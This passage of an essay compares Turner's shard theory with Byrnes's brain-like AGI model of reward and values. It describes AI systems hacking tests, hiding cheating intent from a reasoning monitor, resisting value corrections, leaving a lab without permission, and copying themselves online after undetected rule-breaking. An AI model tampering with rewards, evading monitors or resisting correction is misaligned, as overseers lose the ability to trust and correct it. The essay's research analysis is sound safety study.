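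He admits that reward spreads to things associated with it. After playing *Untitled Goose Game* with his girlfriend, he became fond of geese and now apparently finds it rewarding just to think about them. Things people value therefore tend to become rewarding in themselves, which makes it harder to separate the soldier's loyalty from his reward system.

Turner cites a 1986 medical report to show what pursuing human reward more competently looks like. Doctors had put an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain, and she found that turning it up gave her intense erotic pleasure. Over the next two years she lost interest in her husband and children, spent whole days using it, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner thinks people are lucky not to be inner-aligned to a reward system like that.

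Pope argues that if human values come from inner alignment failures, then such a failure is the only process known to have produced them, since they have been found only in humans. Researchers who try to eliminate inner alignment failures would therefore be ruling out the only method known to work. He thinks they should first study which values result from which failures, and then try to arrange a failure that gives an AI values compatible with people's.

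Turner guesses that this evidence is worth "around a bit or so" against the split. One bit halves the odds, so someone 80% confident in the inner-outer approach (4 to 1) would drop to about 67% (2 to 1). This seems a fairer measure than Pope's "only known method" argument. Billions of people have formed values this way, but they all have the same basic kind of brain, so they are closer to one example of a design than to billions. Turner answers the objection that airplanes don't flap their wings by saying that copying biology has often worked too, and that the human case is still some evidence.

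One critic accepts much of shard theory but thinks people's values come mainly from a long process of social construction. In his view, people absorb these values largely through language, grounded in innate drives. If so, the soldier's patriotism owes as much to his culture as to his own history of rewards, and reproducing the process in an AI would take more than the right reward schedule.

Turner also thinks complete inner alignment is unnecessary. A mind can have many values and choose plans that serve several at once, unlike the AI Christiano had described, which optimizes only in pursuit of the outer objective. Someone who likes both apples and bananas can buy them on the same trip. Turner expects that an AI that strongly valued both protecting people and making paperclips would do both. This makes it easier to avoid total failure, but also harder to succeed completely. A weak value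 might not survive, since an AI could decide to get rid of it, as someone afraid of spiders might go to exposure therapy. In 2022 Turner hadn't yet worked out which combinations of values would be safe.

Another researcher agreed that an AI needn't adopt the outer objective as its own, since an uploaded copy of a very ethical person could be safe while having many other goals, but wanted to keep a revised two-step plan. First, designers find a way to score an AI's behavior across all situations, including rare ones that never come up in training, such that any AI with a nearly perfect score would be desirable. Then they find an AI that scores that well, ideally with a mathematical proof that it does. If both steps succeed, the AI is safe whatever its motives, so the split is sufficient even if other routes to safety exist. But the scoring rule has to be right about every AI that might score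 well on it, including one that behaves badly in ways the rule misses. This requirement is close to the robust grading that Turner considers out of reach.

### What Turner rules out and what he accepts

Turner argues that outer alignment, taken literally, is impossible for a physical reward. Suppose a device reliably outputs high numbers when an AI is doing what people want. The AI could get still higher numbers by modifying the device, so an AI that can affect the world and searches for the highest output will tamper with the device or do something else nobody wanted.

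Penalizing tampering doesn't help, because the penalty lasts only until the AI has finished tampering. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,000. Tampering loses 100 points per step for 5 steps, then earns 10 per step for the remaining 995, for a total of 9,950 − 500 = 9,450. This argument applies to an AI that is trying to maximize the device's output. Designers could still use the device to train an AI that wants something else.

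For that reason, Turner objects less to a looser definition from Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, in which designers want a model with the goal that the reward function *describes*. If the reward is for getting gold coins, they want an AI that cares about gold coins. Turner imagines watching an AI through one-way glass as it solves mazes, and pressing a reward button each time it seems to reach the coin honestly. A clever AI could fool him by putting a fake display over the window. But if training has produced an AI that wants gold coins, it has no reason to fool him, and the flaw in the reward does no harm.

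Turner wrote Hubinger's side of this exchange himself, and Hubinger called it a reasonable representation. In it, Hubinger accepts the point in principle but expects designers to need more reward data in practice, to rule out an AI that wants silver coins or one that deceives them. Turner concedes that the looser definition is compatible with some shard theory stories. He also quotes Hubinger as saying that the biggest mistake in the original terms was to assume a single route to alignment, in which designers first find a loss function that captures what they want and then aim for a model that optimizes it.

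## Where Byrnes and Turner part, and what the evidence shows

Byrnes and Turner agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Neither wants an agent that matches its reward perfectly, Byrnes because it would wirehead and Turner because of what happened to the woman with the electrode. They also use similar examples. Byrnes describes a drug that people refuse to try. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner describes a person who likes candy and swears off dentists, and so never gets the rewards a dentist's office would have supplied. Turner was criticizing one of Hubinger's definitions, which depends on how a model would turn out given unlimited data. An agent that chooses where it goes also chooses its data, so Turner couldn't tell what "unlimited" meant.

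Turner's essay doesn't discuss Byrnes's definitions, though. It argues against a plan to write an objective that is safe to maximize and then build an AI that only maximizes it, which isn't Byrnes's plan. Much of their disagreement about the inner/outer split shows up only when one compares their texts. They came closer to a debate in 2022, when Byrnes commented on the first shard theory posts.

### Byrnes's comments on shard theory

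Byrnes accepted much of *Reward is not the optimization target*, but said he would have limited it to a class of model-based learners that includes people. He would also have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward, where the post says it won't. A year later, Turner instead limited the post to model-free methods.

Byrnes also answered Christiano's objection that Turner's argument needs reward and task completion to match perfectly. If they match in the first few cases, the agent may come to want the task done, the reward, or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it wants the task done and understands its own situation, it can avoid cases where the two differ. Byrnes pointed out that an agent that explored everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head, so designers will presumably build agents that can decide in advance what not to try.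 The same foresight lets an agent refuse cocaine. Byrnes was glad that agents might avoid wireheading, but "very unhappy" that they might lock in their values before programmers had got them right.

Byrnes also commented on *Shard Theory: An Overview*, a summary of the theory on which he, Turner and Pope had all given feedback. He agreed that model-based reinforcement learning tends to produce a mess of desires that don't fit together, but he mainly objected to the post's optimism. He argued that an AGI might make its desires more consistent by erasing some of them, as people try to lose their taste for junk food, and that the erased ones might include its concern for human flourishing. A commenter replied that designers who understood how rewards form values could also shape how those values interact. Byrnes thought this would be harder than shaping the values themselves. A programmer can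 guess what an AGI is thinking about when it is looking at something, and reward it accordingly, but would probably need powerful interpretability tools to do the same when it is thinking about its own preferences.

### A planner or a network

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes desires from behavior. He wants to visit Paris, for example, but never has. In a brain-like AGI, a desire is stored in the value function whether or not the agent ever acts on it. He thinks the distinction is much fuzzier in systems like chatbots, where training adjusts the network's outputs directly.

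Turner mostly has the second kind of system in mind. His December 2022 essay quotes Charles Foster, who asks what anyone gains by explaining an agent as a smaller agent inside it that consults an evaluator, since the smaller agent's decisions then need explaining too. That is a fair question about an AI that searches for plans a simulated expert would grade highly. Byrnes can answer it, because the Thought Generator in his model has no goals of its own. The value function stores the agent's wants, so it isn't an outside judge that the agent is trying to impress.

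Turner's warning about agents that chase high grades therefore doesn't apply directly to Byrnes's value function. But the Thought Generator gets better at producing thoughts with high valence, and some of those will be plans that the value function overrates.

The chisel view is also compatible with value functions. In Turner's own worked example, a network learns to play Pac-Man through temporal-difference learning, the kind Byrnes describes. It estimates the value of each move, and as it runs into ghosts and eats dots, each prediction error changes those estimates slightly. The network never has access to the reward function itself, so someone could overwrite the reward code between updates and restore it in time for the next one without changing what the network learns. Turner asks what each update builds, while Byrnes also asks where the updates are heading and argues that they keep pulling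 the estimates toward the reward function.

Some predictions do depend on how the agent learns. In the discussion of Turner's reward post, someone imagined an agent that likes raspberries and knows that blueberries would bring it a high reward. Byrnes's account implies that the agent will avoid blueberries so as not to start wanting them. The 2019 paper on learned optimization seems to imply that it will eat them to keep training from changing its love of raspberries. Byrnes thought the two accounts assumed different learning rules. The 2019 paper mostly assumed updates at the end of each episode, which work somewhat like evolution in that an agent that scores well keeps its goals, whatever its reasons for scoring well. Byrnes's agent learns moment by moment, so eating the blueberries would change what it wants.

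### Compassion for distant aliens

Turner uses the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to argue that human values are mismatched with reward in a useful way. Byrnes explains differently why people care about others, and he illustrates his explanation with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

In a thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers Byrnes a button. If he presses it, a speck of dust will land in the eye of an alien too far away for any signal to pass between them, and Omega will prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Nobody will ever know. Byrnes presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by day 10 the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea, which he refuses to do.

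In the comparison case, an AGI breaks a small rule in the lab, gets away with it and benefits. It learns that breaking rules undetected is a good idea, and ends up copying itself across the internet. Byrnes asks why he doesn't learn the same lesson from his own first press of the button.

He answers that thinking about the aliens' suffering is immediately unpleasant, like stubbing a toe. His own reward function responds to the thought of a crime, while the AGI's can't respond to a crime that nobody detects.

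This still leaves open why he doesn't gradually learn to stop caring about people he never sees. Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a learned predictor to recognize when another person is involved. The predictor learns only when someone is there, but it still responds to thoughts at other times, including thoughts about aliens who have no faces and speak by gurgling.

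Byrnes doesn't discuss the soldier, but his account applies easily to the case. The soldier finds the thought of his friends dying punishing and the thought of saving them rewarding, so reward is still supporting his loyalty when he jumps. Turner partly agrees, saying that things people value become rewarding to think about, as geese did for him. They still differ on where that reward comes from. If it is only a learned association, it should fade once nothing rewarding follows, but it should last if an innate circuit keeps supplying it.

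Designers would draw different lessons from the two accounts. Pope advises designers to arrange the right inner alignment failure, which makes sense if ordinary rewards plus the right history can produce compassion. If Byrnes is right, copying the history without the circuit would produce an agent that gradually learned not to care.

Neither account has experimental support, and Byrnes calls his version oversimplified. One commenter thought that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that policing and mutual dependence explain more of people's good behavior than compassion does. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt little about it. Byrnes agreed that callousness is common. He considers it the default, like his own indifference to whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, and he uses compassion only to show that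 a learning system can have it at all. That shows his kind of reward is possible, but an AGI with a faithful copy of the human circuit might still be callous.

### Whether an AGI's childhood lasts

Turner thinks early and middle training matter most, and his comparison with raising children suggests that a good upbringing could do much to align an AI. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued similarly that a good reward function doesn't align an AI, just as gene editing doesn't make a baby into the next Nelson Mandela.

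Byrnes answered that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities, and are about as similar when raised by two families in different towns as when raised by one. He conceded that a twin of Mandela's who lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. He also agreed that designers need to plan the reward function and the training environment together. But he thinks no environment can make up for a bad reward function, and that every reward function in the research literature so far is bad in this sense. An AGI that keeps learning will also end up in the real world, which its programmers can't arrange the way they arrange a training run.

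Under the update rule from the food example, the effect of early training could wear off. Suppose that training leaves an AGI valuing honesty at +8, even when nobody could catch it lying. Once the AGI starts work, honesty in such cases takes some effort and brings a reward of −1, with no later reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value after n experiences is −1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls to about 2.1 after ten experiences and below zero after 21. If the learning rate in those cases were zero, as Byrnes thinks it is for compassion toward absent people, the value would stay at +8.

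The twin evidence is weaker than Byrnes makes it sound. Identical twins share all their genes, including those that affect how they learn, so their similarity doesn't isolate the effect of the reward function. Parents also have far less control over a child than programmers have over a training run. The studies show that ordinary differences between families matter little, but they don't show what a deliberately designed childhood could do.

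Byrnes also describes ways in which early values can survive. One is a self-sustaining reaction. For example, if the idea of a spider causes fear, the fear seems to confirm that spiders are frightening, and thousands of harmless encounters may not remove it. He considers such cases exceptions. Another is self-protection, in which an agent resists changes to its values. Byrnes expects this by default. Someone campaigning to prevent nuclear war, for instance, will refuse a drug that would leave them content with the world as it is. He lists Turner's 2022 post *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* among the hopeful versions of this idea, in which an AI with good motives keeps them from being corrupted. But he doesn't think self-protection is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

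If an AGI does protect its early values, Turner is right that early training matters most. He even worries that later corrections could do harm. In his example, an AI that cares about people leaves the lab without permission because a test scenario has convinced it that someone outside is dying. Penalizing it for leaving would make it less inclined to help. But he acknowledges that an AI that settled on bad values could probably block later corrections too. Byrnes and Turner therefore both need the AI's values to be good by the time it can defend them. Byrnes is much less confident that they would be, and he expects the reward function to keep changing any values the AI doesn't defend.

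### More hacking from perfect labels

Turner had set a deadline of about a year for verified findings from the chisel view, and it passed in December 2023. In August 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner published *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which reports an experiment that Turner now counts in the view's favor. They tried to make a language model cheat more by training it only on honest answers.

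They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests no matter what, it hacked 28% of the time. They took up to ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked the set by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they deleted the instruction and trained the model on these examples.

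On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more than before. Hacking fell when the instruction stayed in the training data. The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. In half of the examples, the reasoning mentioned a test case. In 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning discussed working around the error, but the model then wrote correct code.

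The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. They reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, but ordinary training on honest answers reduced it more.

If training selected only for good outcomes, the hacking should have gone down. The result supports Turner's claim that the reasons behind a rewarded action matter too. He had suggested beforehand that training with perfect labels might still go wrong, though he says his prediction wasn't precise. Commenters replied that researchers had described and demonstrated bad behavior from correctly labeled training before anyone compared reward to a chisel. Turner acknowledged that Byrnes was perhaps an exception to the older way of thinking about reward.

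One commenter noted that the training examples included the written reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to write more of it. This further limits what the result shows about Turner's 2022 claim, which was about the hidden computations that produce an answer. Training could in principle strengthen different computations and still produce the same text. A run on the answers alone would have helped to separate learning to write the reasoning from strengthening the computations behind the answer, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable. They had seen the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they thought the effect was almost certainly not why leading models hack.

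Training in the experiment consisted only of imitating selected answers, with no reward signal or value function. Byrnes's model does suggest a parallel, because if an agent thinks about cheating just before an honest success, that thought may get some of the credit. But a value function that kept learning could later learn that cheating isn't rewarded. Commenters asked what would happen if the training ran much longer, or if ordinary reinforcement learning followed it. The experiment didn't include those runs, which would bear directly on whether early effects last.

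### A penalty on written reasoning

A second result concerns a reward that depends on something like thoughts. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks while a second model checked the first one's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat. When they penalized those signs, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating. They advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

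This result fits the chisel view, since the penalty changed the part of the process it was applied to. It fits the ordinary view just as well, because a model that doesn't mention its cheating avoids the penalty. So, unlike the perfect-labels experiment, it doesn't help decide between Turner and his critics.

The OpenAI experiment is more awkward for Byrnes, who puts his hopes in rewards that respond to thoughts. The obvious reply is that written reasoning is output, which a model can change without changing its underlying plans. A tool that read a value function directly might be harder to evade, but the experiment can't show whether that is true, or whether an agent with a separate value function would come to dislike cheating itself. It shows that a penalty on visible signs of bad thinking can remove the signs faster than the thinking, and any tool for reading an AGI's thoughts would have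 to avoid the same failure. The compassion circuit, as Byrnes describes it, partly avoids this failure by not updating when no one is there, though a person can still learn to avoid thinking about suffering.

### Whether the argument covers language models

Both experiments used language models, which Byrnes distinguishes from brain-like AGI. One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* said he would rather the world be ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morals than by a randomly chosen human. Byrnes replied that today's language models are "basically fine", mainly because they learned by imitating people. He expects a later kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. Even if AIs keep learning that way, he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence, and competition to favor AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules.

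He also thinks that language models' abilities come mostly from imitation and don't reach far beyond what people already know. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models were at least doing more than copying. The people who set the problems already had solutions, so the contest didn't test whether models can go beyond human knowledge, but models have improved a great deal since then.

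We can't tell from the Olympiad scores how much of the models' skill came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. If it came mostly from imitation, imitation can teach a model to solve problems it has never been shown. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning, Byrnes's argument about scheming applies to these models, because he says it would cover language models whose competence comes mainly from that source. He would then have less reason to distinguish them from the AGI he fears, although their habits of imitating people may still make them safer.

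Byrnes's worry applies to language models more easily than his definitions do. A language model could learn to scheme from reinforcement without having a separate value function to compare with its reward. His definition of inner alignment would then not apply, and researchers would have to ask directly what the training has built, as Turner recommends.
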